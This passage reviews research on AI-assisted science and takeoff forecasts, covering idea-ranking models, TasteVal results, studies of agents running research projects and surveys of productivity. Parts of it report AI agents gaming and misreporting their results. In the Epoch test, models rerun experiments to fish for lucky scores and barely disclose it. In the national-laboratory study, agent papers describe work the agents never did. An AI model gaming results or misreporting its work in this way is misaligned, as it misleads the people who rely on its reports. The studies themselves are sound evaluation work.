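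*Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009), a blog post about Jones's paper, summarises evidence from a large data set of inventors. Age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time. Specialisation and teamwork also seemed greater in fields with more to learn, but age at first invention hardly differed between fields. People in fields with more to learn seem to cope by specialising more narrowly, so they lack knowledge of neighbouring areas, some of which a literature tool could supply.

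Easier access doesn't guarantee bolder research, though. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI helps firms reach distant fields, but it also speeds up innovation by everyone else. Radical discoveries are therefore replaced sooner and earn money for a shorter time, so firms have less incentive to attempt them. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, cites an analysis of 41 million natural-science papers in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. That analysis isn't specific to literature tools, and adopters may differ from other scientists in ways besides their use of AI.

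### Access and prediction in one formula

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) models how hard it is to access existing ideas and to judge which combinations of them are good.

In this model, the world has A ideas and one researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas when the world has 100, and 100 when it has 10,000, so the share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. This falling share represents the burden of knowledge. The parameter φ covers what researchers can look up as well as what they remember, so better search tools raise it.

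Ten ideas can be combined in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, if we include single ideas and the empty combination to keep the formula simple. In general, Z = 2^(A^φ), and

discoveries per researcher = β × (Z^θ − 1) ÷ θ.

Here β is a general productivity factor, and θ reflects how well researchers can find the valuable combinations among the useless ones. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes β ln Z, which is proportional to A^φ. A researcher who can reach twice as many ideas then makes only twice as many discoveries, although the number of possible combinations grows much faster. Agrawal and colleagues compare this to a researcher who starts from something that works and changes one element at a time. A higher θ means the researcher can search a larger fraction of the possibilities.

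AI can raise both φ and θ. The paper's examples include BenchSci for φ, a tool that extracts results about laboratory compounds from millions of papers, and Atomwise for θ, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs. The table shows the number of discoveries for some invented parameter values, with A at 100 and the results scaled so that the top left cell is 1.

| | Access to 10 ideas (φ = 0.5) | Access to 16 ideas (φ = 0.6) |
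|---|---|---|
| One change at a time (θ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Better prediction (θ = 0.1) | 1.44 | 2.89 |

Better access raises output by 58 per cent for a researcher who predicts badly, but doubles it for one who predicts better. Reading therefore helps people (or AI systems) more when they can tell which of the things they have read belong together. Pooling knowledge also helps better predictors more. If θ is 0, merging two equal teams does not change their total output, but if θ is above 0, the merged team discovers more.

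In the long run, the model's growth rate settles at λn ÷ (1 − φ), where n is population growth and λ discounts for researchers who duplicate each other's discoveries. If λ is 1 and n is 1 per cent, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. Raising θ speeds up growth only temporarily, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the possible combinations eventually become too numerous for any prediction technology to handle. If θ stayed even slightly above 0, growth would eventually accelerate without bound. They chose the assumption partly to rule that out, so we can't use the model to judge whether AI will cause explosive growth.

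The permanent gain from access requires the tool's advantage to keep widening as knowledge grows. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the number of ideas within reach by 1.6 when the world has 100 ideas, and by 2.5 when it has 10,000. A tool that always doubles the number of ideas people can reach acts like a higher β once θ has fallen to 0, and a higher β doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

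### Ranking ideas before testing them

The 2019 formula has no separate cost for testing a combination. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl made testing central to a later model, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023). A drug company, for example, has a vast number of possible molecules and pays for each test. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's intuition or an AI, gives each molecule a probability of success, q. The company tests the molecules in order, most promising first, until one succeeds or the next isn't worth testing. If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, a molecule isn't worth testing when its q is below c.

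The probability of finding something in the first z tests is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_z).

A better predictive model raises the probabilities at the top of the list and usually lowers those further down. If it raises the chance of having succeeded by each point on the list, up to where the company would have given up, the company is more likely to succeed, needs fewer tests on average and makes more profit.

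### A hundred ideas and ten tests

Suppose an AI lab has 100 ideas for improving a model. Five of them would work, but the lab can run only ten tests. If it chooses ideas at random, it finds 0.5 working ideas on average and has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose an AI system labels each idea as promising or unpromising, and correctly labels 80 per cent of the good ideas and 80 per cent of the bad ones. It labels 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones as promising. If the lab tests ten of these 23, it finds 1.7 good ideas on average and has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. Most of the ideas labelled promising are still bad, because the original list had so many more bad ideas than good ones.

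| Accuracy of the labels | Good ideas labelled promising | Bad ideas labelled promising | Good ideas found in ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 3 | 38 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 19 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent adds more than raising it from 50 to 80. Experiments are needed to determine how accurately AI systems rank research ideas.

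The labels also change how many tests are worth running. If a success is worth as much as ten tests cost, an unlabelled idea with a 5 per cent chance of working isn't worth testing, but a promising one with a 17 per cent chance is. If a success is worth as much as thirty tests cost, the lab would test all 100 ideas without the labels but only the 23 promising ones with them. Testing one idea at a time until something worked would take about 17 tests on average without the labels, and about five among the promising ideas.

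Suppose another tool now searches the literature and finds 100 more ideas, just as good as the first 100. Of the 200, the AI labels 8 good ideas and 38 bad ones as promising. That is the same proportion as before, so ten tests still find 1.7 good ideas on average. If only two of the new ideas would work, and the lab mixes all 100 in with the old ones, the extra reading lowers the average to 1.3.

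A longer list does help if the AI gives each idea a score instead of a yes or no, because the lab can then take the ten best from a larger pool. Suppose the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves with the same spread, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages sorts 80 per cent of each group correctly. The top ten of 100 ideas would contain about 3 good ones, and the top ten of 200 about 4.2. At 60 per cent accuracy, doubling the list raises the number of good ideas in the top ten only from about 1.05 to 1.2, while keeping the list at 100 and improving accuracy to 70 per cent would raise it to about 1.9. More ideas therefore help a lab little if it ranks them badly, just as access was worth less without prediction in the 2019 model.

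More tests make ranking more valuable at first. With twenty tests, the yes-or-no labels raise the number of good ideas found from 1 to 3.5, a gain of 2.5, compared with a gain of 1.2 with ten tests. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call prediction and testing capacity complements, and warn that the gains from AI may not appear without more investment in testing. But the labels add nothing once a lab can test all 100 ideas, because it finds all five good ones anyway, and only a longer list can then help it.

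The effect of automated coding therefore depends on why the lab could run only ten tests. If its programmers were too busy to set up more, faster coding makes good ranking more valuable, and may eventually make new ideas the scarce input. If it had too few chips, it can still run only ten tests, and a longer list is worth no more than before.

### Which results apply to machine learning

Oettl argues that software differs from drugs and chips because testing is digital as well, so AI can cycle through ideas, designs and tests thousands of times without any physical step. That is true of ordinary software, where running a set of tests costs almost nothing. Testing a new way of training a large model is also digital, but it can occupy many chips for weeks. In this respect AI research lies somewhere between writing software and developing drugs, and ranking still matters wherever the experiments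 are expensive.

In the 2023 model, a company runs fast tests one after another, using each result to improve its predictions before the next, but runs many slow tests at once, even though an early success would have made some of them unnecessary. Small AI experiments suit the sequential approach. Very large ones are closer to the slow tests, so a lab has to choose them before it has learned much from the others, and evidence from the literature can replace some of the missing results.

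Other parts of the model fit AI research less well. The search ends at the first success, but an AI lab wants as many improvements as it can combine. The model also treats a positive test as conclusive, but an idea that works in a small AI model can fail in a large one.

The case for better access is weaker in machine learning than in the examples from biology. Many papers are free to read, so a tool mainly helps researchers get through the volume of reading and recognise what is relevant. It can't retrieve what other companies have learned but not published, including failures that could be among the most useful things to know.

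In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues also expect human judgement to remain indispensable for some stages of research, especially guessing at explanations when data are scarce. They illustrate the gap between humans and AI with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. But they report that the best AI score rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54 per cent in early 2026, against a human baseline of 60 per cent. Solving these puzzles is different from doing research, and such a rapidly shrinking human advantage is weak evidence that human judgement will remain indispensable.

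### The term missing from takeoff models

None of the takeoff models covered so far has an explicit term for access to existing knowledge. A literature tool would fall under the level of automation in Davidson's compute-centric model and under research taste in the AI Futures Model.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl dropped the access parameter from their 2026 model. In this model, research productivity is the product of four factors, one each for generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. Literature review appears in their sketch of the research process but has no factor, and researchers draw on the whole stock of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold research back, but multiplying the factors doesn't fully capture this, because doubling productivity in generating ideas always doubles the research, even in a lab that can't afford to test the ideas it already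 has.

The omission could matter for the rate at which ideas get harder to find, which the AI Futures Model represents with the exponent β (unrelated to the β above). Ideas may get harder to find because good ones are running out, or because researchers have to know more before they can find the next one. AI that reads well helps mainly with the second problem. In the earlier example of a taste-only singularity, progress slowed when β was 0.6 and accelerated when it was 0.4. If the burden of knowledge accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6, and AI removed that burden, progress would accelerate.

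There is some reason to expect AI to reduce the burden of learning existing knowledge. Jones points out in *As Science Evolves* that innovators are not born at the frontier of knowledge and need a long education to reach it, whereas a new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned. But the values used for this burden are invented, and estimates that compare total research effort with total progress can't separate it from a shortage of good ideas. The burden may also be small in a young field like machine learning, where methods go out of date quickly and newcomers can skip much of the older work.

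## Experiments on AI-generated ideas and research judgement

In all these models, the value of AI help with ideas depends on how good the ideas are and how well AI picks the best ones. The modellers mostly had to guess both, but since 2024 several groups have tried to measure them, first by asking experts to rate AI's ideas and more recently by letting AI direct experiments or whole projects.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

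In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, each wrote a research proposal, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine expert reviewers then scored the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.6 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8, but they thought the AI ideas were slightly less feasible.

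Most of the human writers thought up a new idea specifically for the study, so reviewers weren't seeing their best work. The AI system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. The reviewers' judgements were also noisy. They agreed with one another 56 per cent of the time in a comparison where chance agreement would be 50 per cent.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out the ideas. Each expert got one AI or human idea at random, spent more than a hundred hours on it and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

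A forecaster would have put AI's research taste above the experts' level based on the first study, but at or below it based on the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither estimate describes current systems. But the drop is a good reason to distrust any study that only rates proposals. Taste in the AI Futures Model means progress per experiment, which nobody can observe without running the experiment.

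### Predicting which idea will work

An AI with poor ideas could still be useful if it could tell which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. They asked language models which method in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and let it look up related papers. It chose correctly 77 per cent of the time on 1,585 pairs published after its training data ended.

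They also recruited 25 experts to judge pairs of ideas from natural language processing. The experts were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the trained system was right 64 per cent of the time. On unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had generated, the system was again right about 64 per cent of the time.

Suppose the scores of good and bad ideas follow the bell curves used in the example of the lab with a hundred ideas and ten tests. Choosing the better of two ideas 77 per cent of the time then corresponds to sorting about 70 per cent of ideas correctly. The lab's ten best-ranked ideas would include about 1.9 good ones, compared with 0.5 if it chose at random. An accuracy of 64 per cent corresponds to sorting about 60 per cent correctly, which would put about 1.05 good ideas in the top ten. These figures assume that each pair contains one good idea and one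 bad one. Both methods in each of Wen and colleagues' pairs had been good enough to publish, so a lab's own half-formed ideas might be easier to sort.

The experts' result also needs cautious interpretation, because they were judging other people's methods from short descriptions. Researchers usually choose between ideas in a project they know well and can change their minds after each result.

### TasteVal

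*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI handles the longer process of choosing an experiment, learning from it and choosing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, and the AI Futures Project used P-Zero's early results in its August forecast.

Two AI agents share the work, so that taste can be tested separately from coding. The model under test is the Researcher, which reads the task and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results without interpreting them. If a description is too vague to carry out, the Coder sends it back instead of filling the gaps with its own judgement. Human experts can take the Researcher's place, and the Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

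The eight tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of future training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a task they hadn't used. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text in all nine. Every language counts equally, but the pool has over a billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat text in the scarce languages.

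Each run has 40 hours of chip time and at most 120 hours of wall-clock time. Reading and thinking don't count towards the chip time. After each scored experiment, the Researcher receives the experiment's score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set that the Researcher has no access to.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models' figures are averages over six runs per task, so a model's typical run is compared with the best of about three people's attempts.

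Research taste here means compute efficiency. If an expert took all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison is based on how long the expert took to reach the model's final score.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models they tested. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results often differ between them by orders of magnitude. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

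Suppose AI replaced expert judgement for all of a lab's experiments and kept the 2.3-fold advantage. If that saved only chips, then under Greenblatt's formula AI R&D would be 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45) and AI progress 1.3 times as fast. If it also saved the staff's work on experiments the lab no longer needed, R&D would be 2.3 times as fast and AI progress nearly 1.9 times. Both gains would be far larger than the few per cent estimated by counting hours.

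### Compute efficiency and final scores

GPT-4, released in 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03 on the same scale. Among leading models, efficiency then doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0). The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

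Both trends can be right, because experiments usually have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 every time the chip time doubles, and reaches 1 after 40 hours. A model that is 0.1 ahead at every point reaches 1 after 20 hours. It is twice as efficient as the expert, but its score after 40 hours is only 10 per cent higher.

The same invented curve can also make efficiency growth accelerate while final scores grow at a constant rate. If the models' final scores double every 14.6 months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^2.5 as scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5, or one doubling every 5.8 months. As scores rise from 0.5 to 1, it grows by a factor of 2^5, or one doubling every 2.9 months. Real curves are messier, but some of the acceleration since December 2025 could come from the measure itself rather than from models improving faster.

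Efficiency matters to a lab that wants a particular improvement sooner, but the final score is a better guide for a lab that wants the best result it can get from its chips. Progress looks much steadier when measured by final score.

### What the models did with their experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 of the models' official submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" ones combine published methods, "modified" ones change the structure of a published method, and "invented" ones contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

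None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 more from the most efficient runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. In runs at least half as efficient as the expert baseline, most of the models' submissions were composed, whereas older models had mainly tuned. On these tasks, then, good taste mostly means choosing which existing methods to combine. This fits Weitzman's picture of research as recombination, and wide reading ought to help with it.

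The transcripts show some weaknesses in how the models interpreted results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, so it could mistake luck for progress. Older models such as o1 often got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings.

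Extra thinking seemed to substitute for some compute. In one variant, Opus 5.0 was not allowed to sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. It searched the literature much more widely, wrote down predictions and listed in advance the results that would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and it cost 53 per cent more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true effect. This weakly supports Davidson's argument that researchers with plenty of time to think could get by with fewer experiments.

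Models have improved more slowly at forecasting exact results. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error is about halfway between the two. At the current rate, they will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, which is slow compared with efficiency, which doubles every three months. Better forecasts of individual results are therefore unlikely to explain much of the recent rise in efficiency.

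### Putting the trend into forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the AI Futures Model's guess at how fast taste improves with their measured trend. The model ties taste to general capability rather than time, so they expressed the trend in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, while Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 points.

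| | Kokotajlo's August settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of artificial superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The first row changes most because the substitution nearly doubles how fast taste improves, while ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before.

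Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It holds only if taste in frontier research, which uses thousands of chips in parallel, improves as quickly as taste on problems that fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores. Parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, must improve at the same rate. The trend is less than a year old and would also have to last until superintelligence arrives. Models have made all of their progress so far by tuning and combining known methods, so the trend may slow if further gains need new ideas.

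The estimate for the doubling is also statistically uncertain, because its 95 per cent interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes the value of about 8 that the substitution replaced. The forecasters no longer use the August settings.

Other biases work against the models. Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to get the best out of each model, and they spent about a thirtieth as much on Opus 5.5 as on the experts. They also suspect that AI companies haven't yet trained models specifically for this skill.

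They repeated the exercise with the feedback condition of Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate of about 9 per cent a point left out taste and fell short of the 15 or so needed. At a doubling every 4.6 points, better choices add about 15 per cent per point to the effective supply of experiment compute. In a lab where AI runs everything, this would meet the condition for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it meets the condition only in the upper half of that range, and it never does once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. So even a very steep trend in taste gives little support for self-sustaining acceleration while automation is partial.

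### Choosing the next step

TasteVal uses artificial tasks, whereas Anthropic took cases from its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026, on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It looked for moments when the researcher went in a direction that proved unhelpful before the session got back on track. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better.

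Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51 per cent of the 129 cases. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so in 64 per cent.

Anthropic chose these cases because the researcher's decision could have been better, and it says they aren't a fair comparison of human and AI judgement. Almost any sensible alternative looks good compared with a known mistake. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

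These two figures roughly indicate how the model would do overall. If it wins 64 per cent of the time when the researcher is about to go wrong and 20 per cent when the researcher is about to do well, it would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers were about to go wrong in at least 68 per cent of decisions. Few researchers go wrong that often, so Mythos Preview would probably have done worse than the researchers if it had run these sessions by itself.

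The AI could still have been a useful adviser. A researcher who asks for a second opinion can ignore the bad suggestions and follow the good ones, and one suggestion that avoids a two-day detour may outweigh several that each waste a minute. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this benefit, which depends on how well people recognise good advice. Anthropic didn't test that, and it reported how often the AI's suggestions were better but not by how much.

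The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same cases. It suggests that the models' judgement about next steps improved within five months, if one accepts a Claude model as the judge.

### Whole projects

AI has done much worse when it has to carry a project from question to finished result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that the data reaching a model for tables and spreadsheets have changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had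 spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The two reviewers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging rented chips and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas.

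The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small artificial data sets, and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

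A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. But the evidence comes from only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the problem. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

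*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 Epoch AI test that judged AI-generated ideas by measured gains instead of expert opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 chip-hours to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on this method or had internet access.

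Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which is effectively zero. Sol's figure would be 35 per cent without the adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Anyone who wanted to use the results would have had to check everything, which offsets some of the time the AI saves.

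This was a demanding target, since it was a single method that people know about because it worked. Many human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would also have failed to match it.

The results look similar in natural science. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, along with conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

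Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November it repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't build frontier models, so these tasks are only a rough stand-in for AI R&D.

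### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the models' ages. Opus 4.8, which failed in Kirgis and colleagues' test, also fell slightly short of the experts on TasteVal, with an efficiency of 0.84. Opus 5.5 might do better on the same two questions. But Hong tested some of the strongest models available in November and found that they also settled for a first attempt, so age is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

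The type of task explains more. AI does best when it gets quick, reliable feedback and can succeed by improving on known methods.

| Test | Feedback during the work | What success required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A score after each submission | A better combination of known methods | Best model 2.3× as efficient as experts |
| Owen and Bye | Benchmark scores | A new training method | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
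| Kirgis and colleagues | Written reviews by AI | A publishable answer to an open question | Both papers rejected |
| *Into the Unknown* | No reference answer | A sound follow-up study | None of 135 met every condition |

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by removing the validation set and the explanation of the scoring from four of their tasks. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score available. But efficiency fell by about half, as one would expect if the models rely heavily on a clear signal. Both models tried to replace the missing feedback by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often found public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden set, while Opus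 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

Anthropic's best result also comes from a problem with a clear score. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

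Feedback can't be the only thing that matters, because Sol and Fable 5 had benchmark scores to work with and still failed. Their task also required an invention. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to show that some improvements go much deeper than others. Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that came from original research by people, cut training time by 21 per cent in one step. Neither TasteVal's models nor its experts, who had 40 chip-hours, proposed anything of that kind, so the benchmark can't measure the gap between people and AI at invention.

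How much the models' weakness matters depends on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress is incremental: people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI that is good only at checkable improvements could already speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Suppose AI's advice doubles a lab's incremental algorithmic progress and does nothing for the rest. Total algorithmic progress would rise by 75 per cent if three quarters of it is normally incremental, but by only 25 per cent if one quarter is. These gains would shrink over time if incremental work mostly refines earlier inventions and new inventions don't arrive any faster.

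Takeoff models with a single number for taste can't represent this difference. ronbodkin's adapted forecast comes closest because it has separate rates for transfer and validity. TasteVal provides evidence of fast improvement where scores are available. The failures on whole projects are consistent with lower skill where there are no scores, but nobody has yet run the open-ended tests on enough generations of models to say how fast that skill is improving.

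### Tools for reading and synthesis

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI help with reading. METR has run a randomised trial of AI help with software development, but no published controlled trial appears to have tested whether a literature-synthesis tool makes researchers produce more or better research. The speed-ups for reading in task-based models are therefore assumptions, as is any effect of reading on which experiments researchers choose.

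The closest evidence suggests that finding the right paper is often not enough. When Wen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same retrieved papers as their trained system, it still did no better than chance at predicting which method would win. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper whose method it was supposed to match, which is about as much as a literature tool could provide, and it still scored below the original. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short. These results are for AI working alone, and a human researcher with the same paper might well have reproduced the result.

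Kirgis and colleagues' trial runs suggest the same. With reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature. With it on, the model wrote literature reviews that impressed the experts, but one final paper cited 16 references where the original cited 52, and the other cited about half as many as its original. The experts rejected both papers despite the better reviews. Turning reasoning on changed more than the reading, so these runs don't isolate what the better reviews contributed.

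TasteVal's set-up could be used to measure how much a synthesis tool helps researchers. Its experts all read up on their field before starting, and the same Coder carried out everyone's experiments, so half of the experts could do that reading with the tool and half without. The effect would be hard to detect. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 in two set-ups, with 48 runs in each, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio between them ran from 0.69 to 1.67. With that much noise, an efficiency gain of 15 or 25 per cent would be undetectable, and hiring 48 experts at about $9,000 a run would cost over $400,000.

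## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Tests of AI working alone don't show how much it helps the people who use it, so forecasters have often asked those people. AI improved a great deal between the earliest and latest of these surveys, but much of the variation in the answers comes from how the questions were worded.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
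| Nov 2024 – Mar 2025 | 5 current or former frontier researchers | Speed of the whole company's algorithmic progress | 1.2× |
| Early 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Their own productivity | 2× |
| Feb – Apr 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their own work | 1.4–2× |
| Feb – Apr 2026 | The same 349 | Speed at their own tasks | 3× |
| Mar 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output on their usual projects | 4× |

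### Estimates for a whole company

AI 2027 did the earliest survey. It asked a few researchers at frontier AI companies for the current "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance", compared with having no AI newer than 2022. Four answers ranged from 1.05 to 1.3, which AI 2027 summarized as 1.1 to 1.2. The lowest came from someone who had left the industry's frontier. A fifth researcher said 2.

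Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, so this multiplier should be smaller than the gain in staff productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work 1.4 times as fast to make research 1.2 times as fast. One AI 2027 author suspected that respondents hadn't adjusted enough for this difference, and judged from their other answers that at least two of them had confused the multiplier with staff productivity. AI 2027 used lower figures, 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025.

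A critic argued that the true number was already closer to 2, citing engineers and a physicist who reported enormous gains. The AI 2027 author expected people outside frontier labs to report bigger speedups, because their work depends less on compute and sometimes needs less expertise.

### The value of a month's work

In its survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, METR tried to separate the value of people's work from its speed. To measure value, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, the median answer was 3 times.

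The gain in speed should be larger than the gain in value because people take on less important work when AI makes it quick, as with the engineer who wrote many more pull requests. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

The answers about value aren't very consistent with each other. Extra people are worth less than extra speed, so the number of copies should be higher than the number of months, but it wasn't clearly higher. The fraction should be roughly the reciprocal of the months, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy there too. Respondents seem to have had a general impression of how useful AI is, which they had to turn into a number.

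Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's earlier research on how badly people judge such gains.

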